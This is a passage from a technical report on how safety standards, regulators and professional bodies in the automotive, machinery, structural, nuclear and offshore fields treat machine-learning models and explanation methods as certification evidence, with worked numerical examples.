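ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, has about six pages on machine learning in section D.2. In the final edition (ISO, 2022), Annex D is informative, so it can recommend a test but not require manufacturers to take it.

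A carmaker might require at least 80% of the attribution to fall on the pedestrian in 95% of test images. This criterion would be easy to compute, but like the bearing check it could reject a faithful attribution, for example if the network used the kerb, a reasonable cue, to locate the pedestrian.

The carmaker could also test for artefacts without attributions by putting the same pedestrians against different backgrounds and requiring the network to keep detecting them. If the network detects 990 of 1,000 pedestrians on city streets but only 700 of the same 1,000 on country roads, it depends on the background. The altered images would need to look realistic.

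### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets, safety requirements, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in service. It also applies to systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

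*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues for applying all three documents together because components that ISO 26262 assigns to ordinary quality management, with no safety integrity level, can still cause dangerous behaviour if they contain AI that misperceives the road.

The committee considered AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed product requirements, so ISO/PAS 8800 instead helps each manufacturer build an assurance argument, a structured case that connects safety claims to evidence. According to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), Annex D of the document treats explainability as a safety-related property. That annex is also informative.

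Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA argue that the most popular explanations are the wrong kind of evidence for parts of this argument. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the model, the model makes an error, and the error spreads through the system until the car behaves dangerously. SHAP produces a ranked list of inputs, which doesn't show how one event leads to the next, however accurate the list is.

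One study derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and a University of York guide, and scored six types of explanation method on whether the form of their output could meet each criterion. SHAP met four, partly met six and failed nine. A structural causal model, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with an equation for each effect, met 16 and partly met three. It scored 8 out of 8 points in hazard identification, where counterfactuals, the best of the non-causal methods, scored 3.

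The scores depend heavily on how one reads the clauses. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that they read "causal" strictly, as requiring evidence of what happens when someone changes a variable, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. The requirement also applies to the safety analysis as a whole, so no single piece of software needs to produce the whole chain. An analyst can draw the chain in a fault tree and use a SHAP result as a clue to one link.

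An explanation can have the right form and still be incorrect, as their own experiment showed. They applied seven disturbances, including fog, darkness and brightness, to 1,996 driving clips and recorded how the planned path changed. At the strictest statistical setting, the fitted causal model connected only three of the seven to the path, but a plain comparison of the clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven. Because the researchers applied the disturbances themselves, that comparison is also causal evidence about the driving model, and it needed no explanation method. SHAP had some value as a screening tool. In a set of failures that the driving model's written reasoning did not reflect, SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five inputs 52.9% of the time.

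ISO plans to replace ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) with a full standard. It marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October it registered two new projects, one for vocabulary (ISO 8800-1) and one for general requirements (ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*). Later parts will add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. A separate technical report, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, has been in preparation since June 2026. Measures of explanations would fit well there, though a technical report could only describe them, not require them.

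### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, is binding law. A 2023 correction set its application date at 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. In May 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Regulation's provisions on digital documents and common specifications, but the proposal did not concern machine learning.

Part A of Annex I to the Regulation lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, along with machinery that has such systems built in. Manufacturers can't certify these products alone, even if they follow every available standard. An independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the conformity assessment, either by examining a specimen of the design, approving the manufacturer's full quality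 system, or examining a single unit.

It is unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if its parameters are frozen before sale. Such a model doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, and the Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after sale, which suggests a product that keeps learning. But the recitals justify the rule partly by the opacity of self-evolving systems and their dependence on data, and a frozen network is also opaque and dependent on data. A manufacturer who assumes the rule excludes frozen models risks having to repeat the assessment.

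The question may not matter much for a hand detector. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, as are many presses with manual loading. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent common specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements. The existing standards for protective devices were not written for neural networks, so the maker of a frozen detector would probably need a notified body to assess it anyway.

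Machinery with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy must record data on its safety-related decisions, which makes it easier to investigate, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data remains available for a year. The machinery must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The closest requirement to explainability, in the section on ergonomics, is that such machinery should, where relevant, communicate to operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. This is practical for a mobile robot about to turn left, but not for a press making an emergency stop, because there is no time for an explanation beforehand.

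None of these provisions includes a measure of faithfulness. The AI Act's transparency and oversight duties might also apply from August 2028, unless the Commission limits them for machinery.

### ASME and the uncertainty of a prediction

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) treats trained models as an extension of engineering simulation. Its standards cover verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly), validation (comparing the results with reality) and uncertainty quantification. Its VVUQ 70 subcommittee deals with machine learning in mechanistic and process modelling.

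ASME's V&V 20, a standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, shows what this tradition regards as evidence. If S is a simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error and its uncertainty are

$$E=S-D,\qquad u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_D^2}$$

where the three terms under the root are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. Suppose a model predicts that a press takes 160 milliseconds to stop, and a test gives 150. If the three uncertainties are 2, 6 and 3 milliseconds, u_val is 7. Doubling it for about 95% confidence puts the model's error between −4 and +24 milliseconds. The model might therefore predict a stop up to 4 milliseconds too short, in which time a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 mm.

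A trained model complicates the calculation, because its prediction also depends on the training data and on random choices during training. An engineer could retrain it 20 times to estimate the resulting spread. The formula does not use attributions, but they might help an engineer find the cause of a large error, for instance by showing that the model does not use brake temperature.

### The press, document by document

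The maker of the vision system would start from the hazard analysis and SIL 3. For IEC 61508 it would calculate hardware failure rates, document its development techniques, and show what happens if a camera freezes or a cable comes loose. It would also have to prove that the press stops in time. If the camera takes 33 milliseconds, the network 17 and the brake 150, a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 400 mm before the press stops, so the protected zone must start at least that far from the tool. Waiting for three camera frames to give the same result would reduce false stops but add about 67 milliseconds, which adds 133 mm to the distance. An attribution that takes a second to compute can't be part of the stopping decision, though engineers could compute it later from recorded images.

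Under TR 5469, the network is at level A1, and it falls in Class II if the maker can find enough additional methods. The maker would define acceptable miss rates for bare hands, gloves, poor light and partly hidden fingers, and add a monitor to detect unfamiliar images. The maker could also choose a measure of interpretability and set its own threshold. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply only to road vehicles, but the maker could borrow their methods for finding triggering conditions and building an assurance argument.

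| Document | Main evidence for the press | Would an explanation score appear? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rate, development techniques | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Classification, acceptance criteria for each property, monitoring | Only if the maker chose one |
| ISO 21448, borrowed | Triggering conditions and test results | Optional pass/fail criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800, borrowed | Assurance argument, analysis of errors and their causes | Optional supporting evidence |
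| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, technical file, decision records, independent assessment | No |
| ASME V&V 20, borrowed | Error and uncertainty of a predicted stopping time | No |

The maker could avoid much of this work by keeping the light curtain as the safety function and using the network only to slow the press early. The network would then be at level C and would probably fall outside Part A of the Regulation's Annex I, because it would no longer ensure a safety function. The maker would lose some of the expected benefit, since sheet metal would still interrupt the beams and stop the press needlessly.

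If the maker does rely on the network, attributions are most useful before the final tests. Suppose nearly all the hands in the training images are in blue gloves, and the attributions are highest on the blue areas. The maker would then test the network on new photographs of bare hands and hands in other gloves, and might find that it misses 30 of 1,000 bare hands. A notified body could reject the system on that figure without having to decide how faithful the attributions were.

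## Civil structures and energy installations

Structural engineers often rely on formulas that nobody derived from mechanics. Under the 2004 edition of Eurocode 2, the European code for concrete structures, a beam without vertical reinforcement can carry a shear force, before safety factors and some limits, of

$$r_t=0.18\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{200}{d}}\right)(100\,\rho f_c)^{1/3}\,w\,d$$

Here w and d are the beam's width and effective depth in millimetres, ρ is the ratio of steel to concrete in the cross-section, and f_c is the concrete's strength in megapascals. The result is in newtons. Engineers chose the constant 0.18 and the cube root to fit laboratory tests. The 2023 edition uses a different expression based on a theory of how cracks transfer shear, but other fitted formulas remain in use.

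Structural codes have therefore accepted models fitted to data for decades, and engineers have a standard way to decide how far to trust one.

### From test results to a design value

Annex D of BSI's *BS EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, describes the procedure. Engineers load members until they fail, and measure each member's dimensions and material strengths. They put those measurements into the formula and compare the predicted resistance r_t with the measured resistance r_e. Six invented beam tests might give these results:

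| Beam | Predicted r_t (kN) | Measured r_e (kN) | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80 | 92 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 120 | 144 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 150 | 162 | 1.08 |

The formula is mostly too cautious. The correction factor b is the slope of the best straight line through the origin:

$$b=\frac{\sum r_e\,r_t}{\sum r_t^2}=\frac{65{,}340}{59{,}400}=1.10$$

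Each beam's remaining error is δ = r_e/(b r_t), and these errors range from 0.89 to 1.09. The standard deviation of their logarithms, Q_δ, is 0.089, so the measured resistances scatter by about 9% around the corrected formula.

Future beams will also differ from their drawings. The formula takes the cube root of concrete strength, so a 15% variation in strength changes the resistance by only 5%. For a beam 450 mm deep, adding variations of 3% in depth and 2% in width brings the total to about 6%, so Q_rt is 0.060. The two sources combine to give Q = √(0.089² + 0.060²) = 0.108.

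The safety target comes from a reliability index β, which is 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The procedure assigns a share of 0.8 to the resistance, and 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04, so the actual resistance should fall below the design value in only about 1 case in 850. The design value is

$$r_d=b\,r_t\exp\!\left(-\frac{3.04\,Q_{rt}^2+k_n\,Q_\delta^2}{Q}-\frac{Q^2}{2}\right)$$

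where kₙ depends on the number of tests. With very many tests it is also 3.04. With six it is 6.36, because six results give a poor estimate of the scatter. For a beam with a predicted resistance of 100 kN, the best estimate is 110 kN, but the design value is only 62 kN. If 30 tests had shown the same scatter, it would be 77 kN, and with unlimited tests 79 kN.

If the scatter is too large for an economical design, engineers can add a variable missing from the formula, or split the tests into groups and analyse each group separately. ISO's *Timber structures* also has a clause on determining resistance models statistically, with a worked example.

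The calculation is less exact than it looks. BSI describes the failure probabilities as notional values for comparing designs, which leave out human error, and notes that most partial safety factors in the Eurocodes come mainly from long building experience rather than statistics. In a dissertation on steel design, Tankova found that Eurocode 3 did not treat safety assessment consistently and that some of its rules lacked thorough validation. A committee that demanded a perfect statistical record from a neural network would hold it to a higher standard than some existing rules, although those rules are supported by decades of experience with standing buildings, which a new network lacks.

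### Replacing the formula with a neural network

Annex D calculates b and the scatter from predictions and measurements alone, so an engineer can calculate them for a network too. But the tests must be new to the network. A network with thousands of parameters could reproduce all six results exactly if it had trained on them. The scatter would then appear to be zero, and a beam with a predicted resistance of 110 kN would get a design value of 92 kN instead of 62 kN. Holding back randomly chosen beams may not be enough, since beams from one laboratory share a concrete supplier and test rig. Holding back whole test series would be safer.

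A single figure for scatter can also hide a region where predictions are poor. If a network has errors of 8% on 480 shallow beams and 25% on 20 deep ones, the overall scatter is about 9%, which is far too low for the deep beams. The same can happen with a formula, and splitting the tests into groups works for both.

To account for variation in future beams, an engineer also needs to know how strongly the resistance responds to properties such as concrete strength. The engineer can work this out by hand from a formula. For a network, software can calculate the gradient, or run the network on thousands of beams with slightly different properties. A gradient explanation is therefore already one of the numbers that can be used to calculate the design value. If the network's response is jagged, the thousands of runs will give a better estimate than a gradient at one point.

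The larger difficulty is judging a model's predictions for beams that were not tested. Annex D limits a result to the specifications and loads that the tests covered, unless earlier tests or theory support extending it. The shear formula shows that doubling the concrete strength raises the resistance by 26%, and that the stress a beam can carry falls as the beam gets deeper. For a network with five inputs, an engineer could run 20 values of each, or 3.2 million combinations, and find every dip and jump between the tests that appears on that grid. This would show how the network behaves, but not whether concrete behaves the same way.

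Some models repeat the last value they learnt when they are used outside the range of the tests. For example, a combination of decision trees that predicts the shear stress at failure, trained on beams up to 400 mm deep, would give a 2-metre-deep beam the same stress as a 400 mm one. That is about 30% too high according to the depth factor in the 2004 formula. The formula may also be wrong at 2 metres, but an engineer can see its assumptions and compare them with theory.

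Attributions like those from the fibre-reinforced concrete study could reveal that the network relies on something irrelevant, such as the width of a laboratory's support plates. If an engineer trained a small second model to predict the network's errors, explaining that model could also help find the variable behind a large scatter. But an attribution can't supply the missing test at 2 metres. It would correctly show that going from 400 mm to 2 metres has no effect on the predicted stress, and a designer would recognise the danger only if they already knew about deep beams.

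Several networks may fit the tests equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (2025) calls this the Rashomon paradox. Retraining adds a practical problem. When many earlier tests have confirmed a formula and shown that the scatter is no more than 11%, engineers can take 70% of a single new result as the characteristic value, which about 95% of members should exceed. For the average of two or three results, the BSI table gives 80%. This shortcut depends on the formula staying the same, so engineers would have to confirm a retrained network against tests again before using the shortcut.

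### Professional bodies and the engineer who signs

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) has focused on responsibility. Its *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement. In an ethics column, ASCE (2025) warns that over-reliance on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their competence. ASCE's Task Committee on Machine Learning for Civil Engineering is part of its Structural Engineering Institute.

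The American Concrete Institute (ACI) has a board policy that prohibits people from entering its standards, drafts and committee work into AI tools. The policy protects ACI's documents and does not cover whether a strength model is trustworthy. ACI also has a technical committee on machine learning, Committee 135.

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. On that view, the data scientist who trained the beam network would share the duties of the engineer who uses it. The foundation of the US structural engineers' council (NCSEA) has published a sample AI policy and a getting-started guide for design firms.

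RILEM, an international association for construction materials, published the committee report *Machine learning in concrete durability* in 2025. The Annex D approach is hard to apply to durability because measuring r_e would mean waiting 50 years.

We found no rule on explanations from these American bodies, and Annex D has none either, so an engineer who wants to use the network has to justify it under general duties. Suppose the network predicts 110 kN for a beam and the code formula gives 80 kN. The engineer could design for 80 kN and lose the benefit of the network, or design for 110 kN and show test results for similar beams, the scatter and the range of validity. An attribution of +30 kN to the reinforcement would be useful because the engineer could then look for tests with that amount of steel, but it would not shift any responsibility to the software.

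BSI recommends that a separate organisation check the design of structures whose failure could kill many people, such as grandstands and concert halls. That organisation can repeat a calculation from a formula with a calculator, but it needs the frozen parameters, the software version and the test data to repeat a neural network's prediction. The supplier may prefer to keep these secret.

### Dams, where the explanation is the result

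Dam engineers have used a fitted model in safety decisions since the 1960s, when engineers at the French utility EDF developed it. Instruments measure how far the top of the dam moves. The model separates the effects of water level, season and time, and a common version is

$$u=a_0+a_1h+a_2h^2+a_3h^3+a_4h^4+b_1\cos s+b_2\sin s+c\,t$$

where u is the displacement, h the water level, s the time of year expressed as an angle, and t the number of years since measurements began. Engineers fit the coefficients to past readings.

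Suppose, on a summer day with a full reservoir, the water pushes the top of an arch dam 20 mm downstream, the warm concrete moves it 6 mm back, and slow permanent movement has added 2 mm. The model therefore predicts a net displacement of 16 mm. If its errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, a reading of 19.5 mm is more than four standard deviations too high, and the engineers would check the instrument and inspect the dam. They would also worry if the permanent movement sped up, even if every reading stayed close to its prediction.

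Each part of the sum is an exact attribution, but it may not match how the dam actually behaves. If the reservoir is always full in summer and low in winter, the effects of water and heat are hard to separate from the readings. A split of 17 mm for water and −3 mm for heat gives the same 16 mm. The two splits give different predictions only in an unusual year. With a full reservoir in midwinter, when the seasonal effect reverses, the first split predicts 28 mm and the second 22 mm.

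French authorities supervise dam owners rather than certifying the formula by itself. The owner of a large dam must monitor it and regularly submit a report in which a government-approved engineering firm interprets the measurements. The authorities can demand further studies or limit the water level. Approval therefore covers the organisation, the instruments and the interpretation by engineers, who use the model as one of their tools.

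A neural network might predict the displacement more accurately, but its users would lose the separate term for permanent movement. They would have to recover it from an attribution for time, and they would base safety decisions on that attribution. An unfaithful attribution would therefore be a safety problem even if every prediction were right. A beam designer, by contrast, needs only the predicted resistance and its error.

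### Nuclear regulators

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The paper contains principles for developers and operators, but the regulators state in an opening disclaimer that it should not be treated as requirements or guidance. If one of the three accepts a system, the others can still reject it.

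The regulators are sceptical about explanations, writing that it is "not currently feasible to transparently interpret" how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. This claim is too broad for small decision trees or linear models, but reasonable for the large networks that most concern the regulators. They contrast AI systems with existing control rooms, where operators can memorise the logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions.

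They also see no current method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. Under Annex D, engineers can derive a notional probability from six beams because a beam's resistance is a continuous quantity and its errors follow a roughly predictable pattern. They can therefore leave a margin of a few standard deviations. But a network that decides whether to shut down a pump is either right or wrong, and there may be no near misses before a rare wrong decision.

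The regulators would therefore rely mainly on the design around the AI for safety. Conventional equipment can limit the AI's outputs to a safe range, and independent systems can take over if it fails. The technology should be as simple as possible, which may mean not using AI. The regulators recommend dividing AI systems into small modules with defined functions, partly because this helps explainability, whereas one large model is hard to examine or diagnose. Modules help only if an engineer can interpret the signals between them.

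The paper sorts uses of AI by the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy. When a failure could be serious but people have time to check the output, as with a design tool for safety systems, an engineer could study an explanation before acting. When there is no time to check, as with an algorithm that controls or protects the reactor, an explanation can only help developers beforehand or investigators afterwards.

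One of the paper's examples shows the limits of explaining single outputs. An AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends skipping some jobs. The turbines then trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often than it should. Each recommendation might have a faithful explanation, such as low vibration and a recent inspection, but the danger comes from the combined effect of the recommendations, which the operator would find by analysing the whole plant.

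The regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety as limited, so the approved data-driven methods are simple. In 2021, the NRC accepted a method from the company Analysis and Measurement Services for deciding which pressure transmitters need recalibration. Software compares transmitters that measure the same pressure. If four of them read 155.1, 155.0, 155.2 and 156.4 bar, the average is 155.4, and the fourth is 1.0 bar above it. With a limit of 0.8 bar, technicians would recalibrate only that one. The comparison can't detect drift if all four transmitters drift together, so technicians still calibrate some of them on a rotating schedule.

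The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia then applied to use the method, and the NRC added an online monitoring programme to the plant's technical specifications, which are binding operating conditions. The argument for approval was based on measurement uncertainty and the limits derived from it. Nobody needed a separate explanation, because the four readings show why the software picked the fourth transmitter.

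Later international work has focused on cooperation and good practice. A briefing from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) lists further joint activities that the three regulators had proposed by December 2024. The NRC describes its international work as a way to bring regulators' thinking closer together. The IAEA published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in a series of technical reports with practical examples, separate from its safety standards. No binding nuclear rule on explanations has been found.

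### Offshore plant

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, commissioned a review of AI from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy installations. The review, *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), found no standard or guideline specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. It distinguishes explainability, which helps operators understand a system's logic and when the system will work, from transparency, which shows them what the system is doing and is set to do next. Systems whose recommendations affect safety should offer both.

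Markussen and colleagues nevertheless consider an operator's insight into the process far more valuable, in most cases, than insight into the algorithm. They argue that an AI system may raise no alarm when it meets conditions outside its training, and that its explanation comes from the same software as its error. An operator who understands how pressure and flow should behave in a well can notice the problem from independent measurements, if there is time and the deviation is large enough to see.

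The safety standards they cite also limit how much risk reduction a company can claim for that operator. For a control function without a safety integrity level, as defined in IEC 61508, a company has to assume more than one dangerous undetected fault every ten years. A barrier that a person has to activate should count for a risk reduction by a factor of 10 at most. Together, these limits bring the estimate to about one accident per century at best, or one every two years across a fleet of 50 such installations. A better explanation on the screen might help the operator, but the company could not claim a risk reduction by a factor of 20 for it and would need an independent automatic shutdown instead.

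DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), describes a framework for developing requirements case by case and gathering evidence that a system meets them. It is not specific to oil and gas. Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (a framework for the safe use and quality assurance of AI), explains that the practice's requirements apply to the assurance process. The people responsible for each part of a system make claims about it and support them with evidence, and "assurance contracts" keep the claims for different parts consistent.

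The summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* lists properties of an AI component that may matter, including accuracy, robustness, how well people can interpret the component and how well they can explain decisions made with it. The importance of each property depends on the use, and the effects on people become clear only at the level of the whole system. "Explicability" is also one of the framework's five ethical principles. A project team that follows the framework would decide who needs an explanation, for what purpose and how good it must be, so any threshold would come from the project.

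DNV also expects the evidence to stay current. On its page about the practice, DNV contrasts certificates that are valid for a fixed period, such as five years, with AI systems that need continuous validation. In a March 2026 position paper, it likewise calls for real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. A team that submitted attributions would therefore have to recompute them after each retraining.

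The French classification society Bureau Veritas has come closest to asking for a pass mark for explainability. Its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note for ships and offshore units, recommends that providers evaluate a model's explainability, with SHAP as an example, along with its performance, robustness and several other properties. For each property, the provider should name and justify a metric, and state its possible range, the acceptable score and the result.

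The example report in the guidance note lists minimum acceptable scores of 0.90 for accuracy, 0.85 for accuracy on deliberately disturbed images and 0.80 on images unlike the training data, but none for explainability. As with Trenta's proposed measure, SHAP values can't serve as the score. For a network that finds corrosion in hull photographs, a provider could instead report a normalised AOPC of at least 0.8 and state what replaced the removed pixels.

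## Whether explanations should count as certification evidence

Suppose a manufacturer submits attributions for a bearing monitor, and they peak at the fault frequency, as theory predicts. An assessor must still decide how much they add to the test results. Some researchers want explanations to be central to certification. Many certification experts would use them only to find bugs. One prominent critic would replace opaque models with ones that people can read.

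### Trust by understanding

Vinuesa and colleagues want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanations to structural inspection, in which an inspector looks at why a structure stands up as well as whether it has stood up so far. They are also concerned about liability, because investigators can usually trace the steps that led to an aircraft accident, but this is harder when a model has failed because its inputs drifted away from the training data.

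Vinuesa and colleagues propose that engineers check explanations against conservation laws, stability properties and known scaling relations. Engineers would also expose the model to extreme or unfamiliar conditions and track whether its explanations stay stable, which Vinuesa and colleagues expect to reveal failures long before accuracy scores do. They would treat inconsistent attributions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from noise. Regulators would receive the results as an audit trail. The Perspective article argues for these ideas but does not test them on a product.

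The physics check, which compares attributions with known physics, has the most support. In the bearing study by Decker and colleagues, the networks whose attributions agreed best with bearing physics also performed best on real damage, though only three networks were tested. The check requires first showing that the attributions reflect the model, and Vinuesa and colleagues agree that explanations themselves need rigorous validation.

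Stability is a less reliable warning sign. When the shaft of the example bearing slows from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, the fault frequency falls from 75 to 45 Hz, so the attributions of a detector that works correctly should move with it. If a detector relied on 50 Hz mains hum, its attributions would stay at 50 Hz, and a tester who looked only for stability would prefer it. A better stress test would compare the expected change in the explanation with the actual change. To support the claim about early warning, testers would also have to worsen the conditions gradually on several machines and record whether the explanations change before the errors increase.

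The consistency of attributions across retrained models can be a misleading measure of a prediction's uncertainty. Retrained models may differ in which of a bearing's two matching temperature sensors they rely on and still give the same prediction. The disagreement is a useful warning about what will happen if a sensor fails, but the prediction itself may be quite certain. It is more dangerous when the attributions agree but the predictions are wrong. By the 2004 shear formula, tree models trained only on shallow beams would all overestimate the strength of a 2-metre-deep beam, and their attributions would agree. An engineer who wants to use inconsistency to measure uncertainty should therefore show that predictions with inconsistent attributions are wrong more often than others.

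Vinuesa and colleagues favour standards for each domain over universal measures, since the right level of explanation depends on the risk, the context and the intended use. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) also calls for benchmarks that fit each sector and its regulators, though its main examples are healthcare and finance. The evidence supports this approach. Rankings of explanation methods changed a lot between kinds of data, and checking an explanation against known physics is easier for a bearing than for a concrete mix. The drawback is that each industry has to develop and validate its own test.

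### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed people who work on certification and explainable AI about whether explanation methods should be part of certification and what the methods would have to achieve. They held 17 video interviews between January and March 2024 and excluded two because the interviewees lacked expertise. The remaining 15 experts described their own projects before discussing these questions, and two researchers coded the answers.

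Some of the experts expected explanations to have only a minor influence. They pointed out that thresholds for a model's performance already exist, or doubted that explanations of complex systems could ever be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, found them helpful for debugging. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that finds defects early, even without a score. But they still regarded an explanation as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and considered human inspectors essential.

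Fresz and colleagues summarised the impact that each expert expected:

| Expected impact on certification | Experts |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

All five experts who actively research explanation methods expected at least a medium impact, compared with four of the other ten. If research background made no difference, a split this uneven would arise about 4% of the time. The researchers may have expected a larger impact because they know the methods better or because they are more attached to them.

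Their practical experience was mixed. Explanations had exposed errors in an image model and bias in a text model. But one expert had failed to get useful explanations for time series, and another found that the methods could not detect features in the frequency domain, where engineers look for bearing faults. The conversion step that Decker and colleagues put in front of their networks addresses the frequency-domain problem.

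Almost all the experts thought that explainability can't truly be measured, now or in the future, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. Yet they also repeatedly asked for clear certification requirements, such as specific metrics. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a computer can check whether an attribution predicts how a frozen model responds to a stated change, although only an experiment with people can show whether an operator understands an explanation. The interviewers asked about "explainability/transparency" as a whole, so the answers don't show whether the experts would accept a measure of the narrower property that a computer can check.

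Two experts raised the more basic problem that certifiers have no process for checking whether a manufacturer's evidence is correct. Certifiers check whether the evidence meets the standard and generally assume that it matches the product. That assumption is reasonable for a press's stopping time, which an inspector can measure again. But an attribution may misdescribe the model even when the manufacturer is honest, and different methods may give conflicting attributions for the same prediction. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

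Fresz and colleagues see two options. One is to make manufacturers guarantee that explanations are correct, which the researchers consider hardly possible at present. The other is to have certifiers examine how the explanations were produced, which takes expertise that certifiers may lack. Certifiers could reduce this problem by requiring access to the frozen model. They could then pick 20 records themselves, replace the input that the manufacturer says mattered most in each, and check whether the output changes by the stated amount. This would test only one kind of claim, but certifiers would not have to trust the explanation software.

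The interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is. Fresz and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional networks, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers argue that more interviews with similar experts would add little, because the main opinions had converged. But regulators in other countries, or engineers who assess only aircraft or dams, might answer differently.

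### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong.

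This is a strong argument against surrogate explanations, in which a simple model imitates a complex one, but it applies less directly to attributions. Contributions of 12, 6 and 2 MPa leave out most of what a concrete model does, but they can be exactly right for one mix and one reference. Mistakes arise when someone takes them to show more than that. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which would discourage such mistakes.

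Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs. The main engineering example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few inputs.

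Other comparisons are less favourable to readable models. In the fibre-reinforced concrete study, a linear model did far worse than a combination of many trees. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, compared six models that predict when a patient can come off a ventilator. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, a readable model, scored 0.827. But a simpler neural network scored 0.784 and a random forest 0.748, so being opaque did not by itself make a model better. Rudin could also object that the comparison used a fixed dataset, without the repeated corrections that helped in New York.

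To build a readable model, developers can search a family of rule lists or decision trees for the model f that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{\text{number of training records}}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where the size is, for example, the number of rules. The constant λ is the increase in the error rate that the developer would accept to remove one rule. With λ = 0.01, five rules with 6% errors score 0.11 and ten rules with 3% errors score 0.13, so the search prefers the shorter list. That exchange may be acceptable for sorting maintenance jobs. For a press that may miss no more than one hand in 10 million, λ would have to be about one ten-millionth, and the formula would hardly limit the number of rules. A safety engineer may therefore be unable to get a short model by this route, even with unlimited computing time.

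Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge to build, that companies profit from keeping models secret, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. One of the paper's two policy proposals would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

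The weaker rule would suit certification because it produces a number and leaves the judgement to the authority. Suppose the makers of the helicopter weight estimator reported an average error of 2.5% for their network and 2.9% for a linear formula. Both would meet the 3% limit, and the authority could ask why the helicopter needs the network. If the formula's error were 6%, the reason would be clear, because the formula would miss the limit.

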